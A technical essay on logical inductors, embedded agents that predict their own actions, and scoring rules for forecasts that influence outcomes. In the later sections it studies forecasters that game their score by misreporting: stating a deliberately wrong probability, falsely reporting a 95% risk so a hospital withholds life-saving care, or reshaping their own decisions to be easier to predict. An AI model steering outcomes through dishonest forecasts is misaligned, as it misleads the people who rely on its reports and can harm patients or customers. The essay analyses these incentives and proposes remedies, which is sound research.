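If a model always picks its most probable token, its weights and prompt already determine what it will output tomorrow. Someone who knows both can still be uncertain about the output because they lack the time to compute it, just as we may be uncertain about the 87,653rd digit of π. Standard probability theory can't represent this kind of uncertainty, because it gives probability 1 to every logical consequence of what an agent knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that can represent it.

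The algorithm receives a growing list of proved theorems. Each day it outputs a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence of a formal language, including sentences about its own prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as a probability.

A logical inductor is a market whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. A trader exploits the prices if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, and it is efficient if its computing time on day n is at most some polynomial in n.

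Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and the proof arrives on day 100. A trader that buys one share a day has at most $50 at stake by then, and afterwards it gains 50 cents a day forever. A trader can also profit without knowing whether a sentence is true. If the sentence and its negation together cost 90 cents, buying both earns 10 cents whichever is true.

### The price of a paradox

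Suppose that each day has its own sentence, "My price today is below 80 cents":

| Price that day | The sentence is | Profitable trade | Profit per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 cents | true | buy | 25 cents |
| 79 cents | true | buy | 21 cents |
| 80 cents | false | sell | 80 cents |
| 85 cents | false | sell | 85 cents |

A trader that could buy at every price below 80 cents and sell at every price from 80 cents up would profit whatever the market did. Garrabrant and colleagues rule out such strategies by requiring a trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader may buy one share at 79 cents, sell one at 81 cents and shift gradually between the two, but then it trades nothing at 80 cents.

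Other traders react within narrower bands, which forces the price ever closer to 80 cents. If the price were 79 cents or lower on infinitely many days, a trader could buy on some of those days and gain at least 21 cents per share, waiting for each sentence to be settled before buying the next so that its losses stay bounded. A seller could profit in the same way if the price were 81 cents or higher on infinitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any rational threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, the price of "my price today is below p" tends to p.

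The sentences also can't be true noticeably more often than 80% of the time, because buying at about 80 cents would then be profitable. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the fraction of sentences so far that are true comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) compares such sentences to the paradox of the unexpected hanging, in which a judge tells a prisoner that he will be hanged on a day he doesn't expect it.

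Outside such cases, a logical inductor learns its own prices. For example, it learns to tell with near certainty whether today's price for a sentence is between 60 and 80 cents, provided the price isn't too close to either limit. The margin required shrinks every day but never disappears.

To set the prices for day n, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It combines the first n traders on a fixed list into one, limiting what each can lose and giving less weight to traders further down the list.
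2. It works out how the combined trader's orders depend on the prices.
3. It searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

Step 3 always succeeds because the orders are continuous. Consider a rule that raises the price of each sentence the trader is buying and lowers the price of each one it is selling, within the limits of $0 and $1. By Brouwer's theorem, this rule has a fixed point, where the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't gain anything. The daily gains of at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars add up to less than $1 in total.

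### Trusting one's later beliefs

A logical inductor also learns to trust its later prices. Today's price for a sentence approaches the price the inductor expects on a chosen later day, so it doesn't expect to raise its estimate tomorrow. If it is given that the later price will be above 95 cents, the inductor assigns the sentence a probability of about 0.95 or more, even if today's price is low.

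This trust has a sensible exception for sentences about the future prices themselves. An example is "My price next week will be below 50 cents". Given that next week's price will be exactly 50 cents, the sentence is false, and today's inductor gives it a probability near 0. Given only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents, the probability is roughly one half. A forecaster of this kind would defer to tomorrow's run on most questions but could overrule it on a question about that run's own beliefs.

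These theorems concern long sequences of similar sentences and guarantee nothing about a particular sentence on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no computable function can bound how long the inductor takes to become confident of a theorem. Such a bound would let us decide which sentences are provable, and no algorithm can do that. They describe their algorithm as a theoretical ideal that has no practical use in its present form.

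### Agents that predict their own actions

Unlike a logical inductor, which only forms beliefs, AIXI also acts. Marcus Hutter introduced this idealised agent in 2000. It gives every computable environment some prior probability, with more for simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. But AIXI treats itself as separate from its environment and predicts only the environment. It is also not computable, so the environments it considers don't include any that contain another AIXI.

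*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes embedded Bayesian agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. An agent has beliefs about whole universes, each of which specifies both what it will observe and what it will do. After every step, it updates these beliefs on its action as well as its observation, so its actions can be evidence about the world.

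Suppose such an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agent thinks the other player is equally likely to be a copy that always makes the same choice as the agent or a player that chooses at random, cooperating half the time. Before deciding, the agent also considers itself equally likely to cooperate or defect.

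| Own action | Probability that the other cooperates | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| defect | 0.25 | 2.00 |

The agent cooperates. If it treated its action as an intervention, it would use 0.5 in both rows, expect 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, and so defect. Decision theorists call the first approach evidential decision theory and the second causal decision theory.

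Evidential reasoning misled the model in Ortega and colleagues' game with the prize and the frog, because its random choice of a box was unrelated to where the prize was. But copies of a program do make the same choice. Meulemans and colleagues argue that similarities between agents are common, since many AI systems share a base model and different learners can reach the same solution. Causal decision theorists reply that choosing to cooperate still doesn't cause the other player to cooperate.

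### The grain of truth

A Bayesian agent's prior has a grain of truth if it gives the actual universe some positive probability. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that this limits how much worse the agent's predictions can be than those of the true hypothesis. If the true hypothesis starts with probability 1/1000, the agent's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of the true hypothesis by at most log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. The agent would incur the same extra loss by giving the actual outcome half the right probability ten times and the right probability the rest of the time. Its predictions therefore converge to those of the true hypothesis.

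An agent that is part of the universe it predicts has trouble meeting this condition. If it considers all computable universes, combining their predictions is uncomputable, so none of those universes can contain the agent. Giving the agent a more powerful oracle recreates the problem, because the universes it considers must then contain that oracle too, and combining their predictions requires a still more powerful one. Reflective oracles solve this problem because a program with access to one can predict all other such programs and is itself one of them.

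Meulemans and colleagues use this to build a prior that covers all computable universes and favours simple ones. This prior underlies their reflective universal inductor. They prove that agents with this prior have a grain of truth. When such agents interact, they predict one another consistently, even though each has to predict agents that are predicting it.

They also prove that embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria. In such an equilibrium, each agent's behaviour is close to the best option according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about itself and its similarity to others. Even if the agent predicts events accurately, these beliefs can be wrong about actions it doesn't take, because it sees only the results of the actions it does take.

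The simplicity prior also favours universes that contain similar agents, because one description can cover several of them. This explains why the agents take similarity seriously, but it doesn't show that a particular pair of agents is similar.

### Self-AIXI and joint AIXI

Meulemans and colleagues build on Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt, Hutter and co-authors described in 2023. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It predicts its own future actions, estimates the reward each available action would lead to if it then behaved as predicted, and takes the action with the highest estimate. It plans only one step ahead and relies on self-prediction for later steps. Self-AIXI assumes in its prior that its policy and environment are independent. Meulemans and colleagues drop that assumption, so their agent's own choice can be evidence about its opponent.

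A simpler way to put AIXI inside its world is to apply its simplicity prior to the combined sequence of actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI and show that its predictions can fail even when each observation merely repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the correct next observation doesn't converge to 1.

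This happens partly because of how the agent weighs its hypotheses. Suppose hypothesis X always assigns probability 1 to the correct observation but only 0.5 to the agent's actual action, while hypothesis Y assigns 0.9 to both. Each round multiplies X's weight by 0.5 and Y's by 0.81, so the agent comes to favour Y even though X predicts the observations better. If the actions follow a computable pattern, some other hypothesis in the prior predicts both correctly. Wyeth and Hutter therefore need an uncomputable sequence of actions, chosen to cause the failure.

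Rescaling the agent's probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1 partly fixes this problem. They can otherwise add up to less than 1 because some programs in the prior stop producing output. With the rescaling, the agent learns every deterministic environment of the relevant kind, whatever actions it takes. Whether this also holds for environments with randomness is an open problem.

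The failure may never arise in practice, because joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might not choose the harmful ones. Wyeth and Hutter leave this question open too. They consider the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent approach, mainly because some reflective oracle is computable in the limit, so a program can approximate the agent increasingly well. The hypotheses this agent considers also include its own behaviour, so there is no reason to assume the worst about its actions. In their view, its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation.

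### The five-and-ten problem

All these agents can have beliefs about what they will do, and these beliefs can corrupt the choice. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

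This looks safe, but an agent that searches for long enough always takes the $5. Let S be the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose S has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5.
3. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true.
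4. So if S is provable, S is true, and the agent can prove this too.
5. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S.
6. So S has a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

S is true of what the agent does, but useless for predicting what would happen if the agent did something else. It is also self-fulfilling, like a forecast that comes true because a run reads it and conforms to it.

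An agent can instead consider every kind of proof, starting with the shortest, and act on the first that gives a value for each action. In this case it takes the $10, because the correct proof is very short. But misleading proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict, so in a complicated world the agent may find a misleading proof first.

Using probabilities doesn't remove the problem. An agent that is certain it will take the $10 gives probability 0 to taking the $5, so the usual formula for the expected value of taking the $5 divides zero by zero. If the agent is slightly uncertain, the formula works but can still give bad answers. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, so it expects going right to be disastrous. That expectation may be why it nearly always goes left.

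One remedy is to make the agent try every action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. Demski and Garrabrant suggest having the agent switch to another action whenever it is too confident about what it will do, which makes it behave like a contrary run. Suppose the agent gets its beliefs from a logical inductor, and each day the agent takes the $10 exactly if the inductor's price for "I will take the $10 today" is below 99 cents. By the result on paradoxical sentences, the price tends to 99 cents. The fraction of days on which the agent has taken the $10 repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 99%, and on the other days it learns what taking the $5 is worth.

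These trials show what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the same action as a rule. Suppose everyone explores like this, and an employer who can read the agent's code is hiring a security guard. The employer might not punish a single random theft, but would never hire an agent that planned to steal. Exploration would therefore make stealing look better than it is.

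### Can a deliberator predict its own choice?

Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued that it is a mistake to give an agent credences about which of its current options it will choose, because someone who is still deliberating can't have them. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction.

They argue that the price an agent would pay for a bet on its own action can differ from its credence that it will take that action. On a traditional view, your credence in an event is the highest price you would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens. Suppose approving a request is worth 10 cents less to the refund system than rejecting it, so without a bet it will reject. If someone offers it a ticket that pays $1 if it approves, it gains by buying the ticket and approving at any price below 90 cents. The traditional view would therefore give it a credence of 0.9 in approval, which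 is absurd because it was going to reject. The 90-cent limit reflects only the 10 cents needed to make approving as good as rejecting.

They also argued that such credences would be useless, because the system chooses between approving and rejecting by comparing what would happen in each case, and the probability that it will approve isn't part of that comparison. Levi added that a deliberator who is certain of choosing rationally must rule out every irrational option in advance, which leaves nothing to decide.

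Włodek Rabinowicz and James Joyce replied separately in 2002, and Alan Hájek defended self-prediction at length in 2016. The betting argument seems the weakest of the three. Offering someone a bet on their own choice can change the choice, so the bet is a bad way to measure their credence. That doesn't mean they have no credence, just as a thermometer that warms the water doesn't mean the water has no temperature.

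Joyce accepted that credences about one's own acts don't justify a choice, but argued that they help explain how a decision leads to action. On this view, believing that you will do something can help make the belief true, so a deliberator may form it without the usual evidence. Ismael similarly describes a decision as a self-fulfilling prediction.

Refusing to have these credences also leaves gaps in the system's other beliefs. If tomorrow's refund costs depend on the system's decision, it can't work out a single probability for them without a credence about that decision.

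Whether self-prediction is useless depends on the decision theory. An agent with a reflective oracle can compare its actions as interventions and needs no credence about which it will take. The embedded Bayesian agent needs at least conditional probabilities, such as how likely the other player is to cooperate if the agent does. Levi could allow these without allowing the agent an unconditional credence that it will cooperate. Self-AIXI uses forecasts of its own behaviour, but only of its later actions, which even Levi and Spohn could accept.

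Levi and Spohn seem right on the narrower point that an agent's credence about its own choice can harm the decision if it settles too early, as the five-and-ten problem shows. The agent can avoid this harm and still have such a credence, as long as the credence doesn't determine how the agent evaluates the alternatives.

### What carries over to bounded systems

Small versions of these constructions are practical. A company whose system reacts to a few fixed thresholds could list the relevant queries, turn them into a finite game and compute how often the forecaster should give each answer, without needing an oracle for all programs.

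Continuity is harder to obtain. A language model that writes its forecast to two decimal places has only 101 possible values from 0 to 1, and its later run may behave completely differently given "0.50" than given "0.51". The forecaster can randomise between neighbouring values, as a reflective oracle would, but then its forecast is right only on average. If the system always picks the most probable token, it can't randomise without an outside source of randomness.

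Logical induction suggests tests that can be run without traders or a market. Suppose a model makes sealed forecasts of the probability that it will approve each of 1,000 refund requests, first after reading only the request and again after reading the company's policy. If the first forecasts average 0.60 and the second average 0.75, a trader could have profited by buying at the first price and selling at the second. The early forecasts are therefore too low judged by the later ones, and the company can discover this before the model decides any requests. Matching averages wouldn't show that the forecasts are accurate, because both sets could be wrong by the same amount.

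The guarantees themselves don't carry over. A logical inductor's forecasts eventually become good, but nobody can compute when, and a company needs a forecast for tomorrow. Embedded Bayesian agents need a grain of truth, and nothing ensures that a trained model's hypotheses include an accurate description of itself. Demski and Garrabrant point out that without a grain of truth, a Bayesian's beliefs can oscillate forever and its probabilities may be badly calibrated. Meulemans and colleagues consider AI systems built on models that predict both actions and observations a practical counterpart to their agents, but their theorems apply to such a system only if it meets the theorems' conditions.

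## Which forecast a scoring rule rewards when forecasts change outcomes

Developers score a model's forecasts against what happens and train the model to improve its score. Under the most common scoring rules, a model gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities it assigns to the outcomes, as long as its forecasts don't affect them. If they do, the forecast with the best expected score usually differs from the probabilities the model assigns to the outcomes given that forecast.

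### Honest forecasts when f is constant

Let y be 1 if tomorrow's run approves a refund request and 0 if it rejects it. The quadratic rule, or Brier loss, scores a forecast of p as (p − y)², so lower is better. The logarithmic rule gives ln p if the run approves and ln(1 − p) if it rejects, so higher is better. Developers train language models to predict text by minimizing the negative of this logarithmic score.

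If the forecast is sealed, the run approves with some fixed probability q, and the expected Brier loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecast affects only (p − q)², which is zero when p = q. The rest, q(1 − q), is the variance of the outcome, which the model has to accept. The expected logarithmic score also peaks at p = q, because its slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only there. Here are both rules for q = 0.7, with the absolute error |p − y| for comparison:

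| Forecast | Expected Brier loss | Expected log score | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | −0.611 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.765 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | −∞ | 0.30 |

The Brier and logarithmic rules are strictly proper, so the forecaster's actual belief is the only forecast with the best expected score. Absolute error isn't proper, because a forecast of 1 gets the best expected score whenever q is above one half.

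### A better score for a wrong forecast

Now let the run read the forecast, with f(p) = 0.24 + 0.2p. The only fixed point is 0.3. The expected loss still has the same two parts, but q is now f(p), so the forecast affects both:

| Forecast p | f(p) | Inaccuracy (p − f(p))² | Variance f(p)(1 − f(p)) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.260 | 0.0256 | 0.1924 | 0.2180 |
| 0.2 | 0.280 | 0.0064 | 0.2016 | 0.2080 |
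| 0.233 | 0.287 | 0.0028 | 0.2045 | 0.2073 |
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |
| 0.4 | 0.320 | 0.0064 | 0.2176 | 0.2240 |

The expected loss is 0.24 − 0.28p + 0.6p², which is smallest at p = 0.28/1.2, or about 0.233. A model that minimises expected loss therefore states 0.233 even though it knows that the run will approve with probability 0.287.

Accuracy alone would favour a forecast of 0.3, but a lower forecast makes approval rarer, and a rarer event is easier to predict. Near the fixed point, this gain in predictability is always larger than the loss in accuracy, because the inaccuracy is squared. Stating 0.29 instead of 0.3 adds 0.00006 in squared inaccuracy but reduces the variance by 0.0008.

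The effect can be much larger. For the run that leans towards its forecast, with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the expected Brier loss is 0.3 − 0.1p. The best forecast is therefore 1, which makes the run approve with probability 0.8. The honest forecast, 0.6, has an expected loss of 0.24, compared with 0.20 for a forecast of 1. Under the logarithmic rule, which heavily penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong, the best forecast is about 0.82 and the resulting probability is about 0.71.

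### Why changing the rule doesn't help much

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule fails for some reaction functions, even ones with a single fixed point. Their proof uses a curve, G(q), which gives an honest forecaster's expected score when the event has probability q. For the Brier rule, G(q) = −q(1 − q), counting a loss as a negative score. Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery showed that a rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex (it curves upwards) and the expected score for stating p is the height, at q, of the line that touches G at p. That line lies below the curve everywhere except at p, so any forecast other than q has a lower expected score than q.

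The same upward curve creates the problem. G must rise towards at least one end, so an honest forecaster scores better when the event's probability is closer to that end. In the conforming run, where f(p) = p, every forecast is correct, but the expected Brier penalty is 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 and zero for a forecast of 1. If the reaction is slightly weaker, with f(p) = 0.9p + 0.05, only 0.5 is correct. But a forecast of 1 now leads to approval with probability 0.95, so its expected penalty is only 0.05, and it still scores better than the correct forecast. The same argument works for any strictly proper rule and any fixed point between 0 and 1, provided the reaction is weakened slightly enough.

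For smooth functions, we can also calculate how wrong the best forecast is. If it lies strictly between 0 and 1, its error is

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p).

- f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function, which measures how strongly the forecast influences the outcome.
- G′(p) is how much an honest forecaster's score rises as the event becomes more probable.
- G″(p) is how sharply the rule punishes small errors.

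In the example, f′ = 0.2, and at p = 0.233 the Brier rule has G′ = 2p − 1 = −0.533 and G″ = 2. The formula gives −0.053, which equals 0.233 − 0.287 up to rounding.

The best forecast can be a fixed point only if the right-hand side is zero, which requires either f to be flat at that forecast or G′ to be zero there. For the Brier and logarithmic rules, G′ is zero only at one half. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if we draw f at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that any forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both optimal and correct is 0. The error may still be tiny, and it is zero for a sealed forecast, where f is flat by design.

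The formula also bounds the error. If the slope of f is never steeper than L, the error is at most L/2 under the Brier rule and at most about 0.22L under the logarithmic rule. When L is below 1, dividing these bounds by 1 − L gives bounds on the distance from the fixed point.

### A repair for yes-or-no forecasts

For an event with two outcomes, a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as we like. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules with G′(p) = e^(Kp), for which G′/G″ is 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most L/K. With K = 20, the best forecast in the example is 0.3125 and the resulting probability is 0.3025.

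The drawback is that the rule penalizes errors at some probabilities far more than errors at others. Keeping the error below 0.01 when L is 0.5 requires K = 50, which makes the penalty for a small misstatement about 4,000 times as large at a probability of two thirds as at one half. A model trained on such a rule may forecast badly where the penalty is small. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with comparable accuracy has this defect, and that the defect grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

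With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule works for every f whose slope stays within a given limit. Some error remains, and when the forecast's influence is weak, that error is at least proportional to the limit. A company could use the repair for a forecast of "approve or not", but not for one that divides its probability among approving, rejecting and asking for a receipt.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated how large the errors are under the quadratic rule. With two outcomes and a linear reaction function f, the worst errors match the bound for slopes up to 0.5. They shrink for steeper slopes, because f gets closer to f(p) = p and forecasts can't go beyond 0 or 1. With five outcomes and 948 randomly generated linear functions, the distance between the best forecast and the resulting probabilities, which combines the errors on all five probabilities, averaged 0.10 and exceeded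 0.138 for a quarter of the functions. Errors above 5 to 10 percent were common. But the reaction functions were random, so the averages don't measure how strongly a real system reacts to its forecasts.

### Optimal forecasts and stable forecasts

Whether training leads to 0.233 or 0.3 depends on which part of the loss it responds to. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) named the two results. A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the best expected score when each forecast is judged by the outcomes it would bring about. A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would have a better expected score when the outcomes it brought about are held fixed. Under a strictly proper rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points, because the best forecast for outcomes with probability f(p) is f(p), so p is best only if p = f(p).

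The difference is easiest to see in the gradient, the slope that training follows to reduce the loss. With f(p) = 0.24 + 0.2p, the gradient of the expected Brier loss has an accuracy part, 2(p − f(p)), and an influence part, 0.2(1 − 2p):

| Forecast p | Accuracy part | Influence part | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.160 | 0.120 | −0.040 |
| 0.233 | −0.107 | 0.107 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
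| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.200 |

Training lowers the forecast when the gradient is positive and raises it when the gradient is negative. With the full gradient, the forecast settles at 0.233, the optimal forecast. If the developer treats the outcome as a constant when computing the gradient (a stop-gradient), the influence part disappears and the forecast settles at 0.3, the stable forecast.

### Which training procedures lead to fixed points

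Retraining is the simplest procedure that leads to a stable forecast. The developer collects the outcomes that followed the current forecast, fits a new forecast to them, and repeats. Under a strictly proper rule, each round replaces p with f(p), so the forecasts converge when the slope of f stays strictly between −1 and 1. "Performative Prediction" (2020) proved that retraining converges for models in general if their influence on the data is weak enough relative to the curvature of the loss.

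Gradient descent on observed outcomes works similarly. The model states a forecast, the run ends in approval or rejection, and the developer differentiates the score for that outcome. By then the outcome is a recorded 0 or 1, so the gradient has no term for the forecast's influence on it. The gradient in ordinary pretraining also lacks this term, because the text exists before the model predicts it.

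Policy gradients, a common method of reinforcement learning, instead favour the optimal forecast, 0.233. The developer samples several forecasts, observes the score that follows each, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each score therefore reflects the forecast's own effect on the outcome. If a developer trains a language model this way, using the Brier score of its written forecasts as the reward, training favours the optimal forecast, even though the same score with a stop-gradient would favour the honest one.

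No-regret learning can lead to accurate forecasts or to optimal ones, depending on how regret is defined. Oesterheld and colleagues compare the model's score with the score the best alternative forecasts would have earned on the outcomes that actually occurred. Under mild conditions, average regret then shrinks to zero if and only if the average forecasting error does. If we instead compare the model's score with the score another forecast would have earned on the outcomes it would have brought about, shrinking regret to zero leads to optimal forecasts.

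Prediction markets come close to fixed points for a different reason. A trader who owns shares that pay out if the bank fails would like to raise the published probability of failure, but if each trader has little weight in the market, none can move the price enough to make this worthwhile. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the equilibrium price is then near a fixed point. A single dominant trader would have nearly the same incentives as a single forecaster.

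A stop-gradient doesn't guarantee that a model will never steer. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists several ways steering could still arise. A model might search for the forecast with the highest expected score, or developers might keep whichever trained versions score best. A model trained only on historical data might also generalise badly when its forecasts begin to affect outcomes.

### Finding stable forecasts when the reaction jumps

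A stable forecast may not exist. If the run approves exactly when the forecast probability of approval is at most 0.5, repeated retraining switches the forecast between 0 and 1 forever. The optimal forecast is 0.5, but the run always approves after reading it, so the forecast is wrong by 0.5.

Such jumps occur in practice. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) cite public schools in Wisconsin, where a student's probability of graduating jumps at the predicted score below which schools intervene. Even without jumps, finding a single stable model can be very hard if predictions strongly influence outcomes. Ioannis Anagnostides and co-authors proved that the problem is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows a generally efficient method. But for one probability and a continuous f, repeatedly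 halving the interval finds a fixed point quickly.

Randomising avoids both problems. The forecaster that Perdomo describes, which picks at random among its past rules, can generate those rules with an algorithm due to Vladimir Vovk and co-authors:

1. For each possible forecast, add up the past errors y − p, giving more weight to errors made in similar cases and at similar forecasts.
2. If the sum is at least zero for a forecast of 1, state 1. Otherwise, if it is at most zero for a forecast of 0, state 0.
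3. In all other cases, use binary search to find a forecast for which the sum is zero, and state that.

Perdomo proves that for yes-or-no events, the resulting random forecasts are also approximately stable, meaning that no alternative in a chosen comparison class would have had a noticeably lower Brier loss on the outcomes that occurred. Farina and Perdomo extend this to other losses, and to predictions that influence the cases a model receives as well as their outcomes. They show that after any no-regret algorithm runs for T rounds, a random choice among its T models is stable up to an error of the algorithm's regret divided by T, where regret is the algorithm's total loss minus that of the best single model on the same data.

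A simple example is Leitgeb's rule, which forecasts the share of past approvals. Even when the run approves only if that share is at most one half, no fixed forecast would have scored noticeably better on the resulting record.

This approach may need many rounds, and deploying a new model can be expensive. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) give an algorithm that, for a convex loss, a model with d parameters and a permitted error of ε, needs roughly d × log(1/ε) deployments. Earlier methods needed a number that grew as a power of 1/ε. They also show that randomising is unnecessary if the original conditions on retraining hold, or fail only because the ratio is exactly 1. In either case, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model.

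### Is the stable forecast the one we want?

Much of the research on performative prediction treats stability as second best. Perdomo gives an example in which a forecast of p makes the event's probability p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. The stable random forecast, which stays near 0.5, has an expected loss of about 0.25, almost the worst possible, while a forecast of 0 or 1 has an expected loss of only 0.01. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) likewise describes cases in which methods that find stable points converge to the model with the highest loss.

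The same can happen to our refund model. If f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, retraining converges to the fixed point, 0.5, which has an expected loss of 0.25, the highest of any forecast. A forecast of 0 or 1 has an expected loss of only 0.20, but it differs from the resulting probability by 0.2.

A developer who wants an optimal model can estimate how outcomes respond to forecasts and use that estimate to choose the forecast. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes such a method, by Michael Kim and Perdomo, for cases where forecasts affect only the outcomes.

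Oesterheld and colleagues want forecasts to inform people's decisions, and a forecast that is wrong by 0.2 is less informative. Someone who uses predictions to improve outcomes may reasonably want to choose among their effects. But squared error is a poor measure of those effects, because it rates a world where every request fails as highly as one where every request succeeds. It seems better to include the desired outcome explicitly in the objective, as Perdomo suggests is possible, and to use accuracy only to judge forecasts.

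Hudson gives an example where the difference could lead to deaths. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No forecast is correct, and the best-scoring one is exactly 70%. The patient then gets no extra care and has a 90% risk of dying.

### Making forecasters compete

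The hospital could ask for two forecasts instead, one for each treatment, and choose the treatment with the lower risk. Each forecast would concern a fixed treatment, so stating it couldn't change the risk it describes. But the forecaster could still influence which treatment the hospital chooses. If the forecaster honestly reports 90% without extra care and 20% with it, the hospital gives the care, and the expected Brier loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the forecaster falsely reports 95% with extra care, the hospital withholds the care, and the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

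Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule prevents this when one forecaster advises someone who always takes the option that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so nobody has to specify how good each one is.

Hudson solves this by using at least two forecasters and scoring each by how much better it does than the others. The hospital judges each treatment by the most favourable report about it. Suppose A falsely reports 95% with care while B correctly reports 20%. The hospital acts on B's report and gives the care, and A's expected loss is 0.5625 higher than B's. If both report 95%, their scores tie, and either can gain 0.5625 by reporting 20% instead. Steering the hospital toward a treatment whose outcome is easier to predict no longer helps a forecaster, because it makes the task easier for both.

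Hudson proves that honesty is always an equilibrium under this arrangement. In every equilibrium, the hospital chooses the treatment it would prefer if it knew the true risks, and forecasts for that treatment are honest. Forecasts for rejected treatments may still be somewhat inaccurate, unless the hospital occasionally chooses those treatments at random. Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule with these benefits must be zero-sum in this way, and infers that the right incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

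The theorems assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, that the hospital follows its decision rule, and that each forecaster treats the others' reports as fixed. Two copies of one model might instead reason that they will always give the same report. They would then expect to tie whatever they reported, so neither would expect to gain by reporting honestly.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately included the gradient through the forecast's effect on the decision. Accuracy and the decision-maker's results both kept improving with competition. Without it, the decision-maker's results stopped improving early, and the networks became more accurate about the chosen action but eventually much less accurate about actions in general.

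In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer. Training each network against a slightly different version of itself removed the steering faster than cutting the gradient through the decision did. The results held under several changes to the setup, but Hudson notes that nobody has yet shown that the method works in complex environments or on real data.

Joint scoring suits a company that uses forecasts to choose how to handle a request, because the model can give a separate forecast for each procedure. If tomorrow's run reads the forecast itself, Hudson's theorems don't apply directly, but competition can still help. Suppose two forecasters state p and 0.3, and their average m makes the probability of the outcome f(m) = 0.24 + 0.2m. The first forecaster's expected advantage over the second is then −0.8(p − 0.3)², so it does best by also stating 0.3.

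### Scoring a model on forecasts of its own behaviour

A model that forecasts its own decisions can also improve its score by changing how it decides. If it approves a type of request with probability 0.7, even the best forecast, 0.7, has an expected Brier loss of 0.21. If it always approves or always rejects these requests, it can forecast its decisions with no loss. Sealing the forecast doesn't prevent this, because training on the score can change the weights that produce both the forecast and the decision.

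The score rewards consistent decisions equally whether they are correct or wrong, and it discourages randomness even where randomness is useful, as in choosing which claims to audit. Some companies might still welcome more consistent decisions.

To avoid this pressure, a developer can score the forecasts against the decisions of a copy of the model whose weights are frozen during training. This stop-gradient on behaviour removes the incentive to change the model's decisions, although training on forecasts may still change them as a side effect. The copy becomes outdated as the model changes, so the developer has to replace it periodically.

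If the run reads the forecast, the company can run tomorrow's decision twice, independently, with the same forecast p in the prompt. Weather forecasters can't repeat a day this way. Let y₁ and y₂ be the two results, and let the model's penalty be (p − y₁)(p − y₂) instead of (p − y)². Because the results are independent once p is fixed, the expected penalty is (p − f(p))². This has no variance term, so it is zero at a fixed point and positive for any other forecast. In the example with f(p) = 0.24 + 0.2p, 0.3 now scores better than 0.233. This doesn't contradict the theorems about proper scoring rules, which cover rules that use a single observed outcome. The method also works for three or more possible outcomes if we add up the products for each one.

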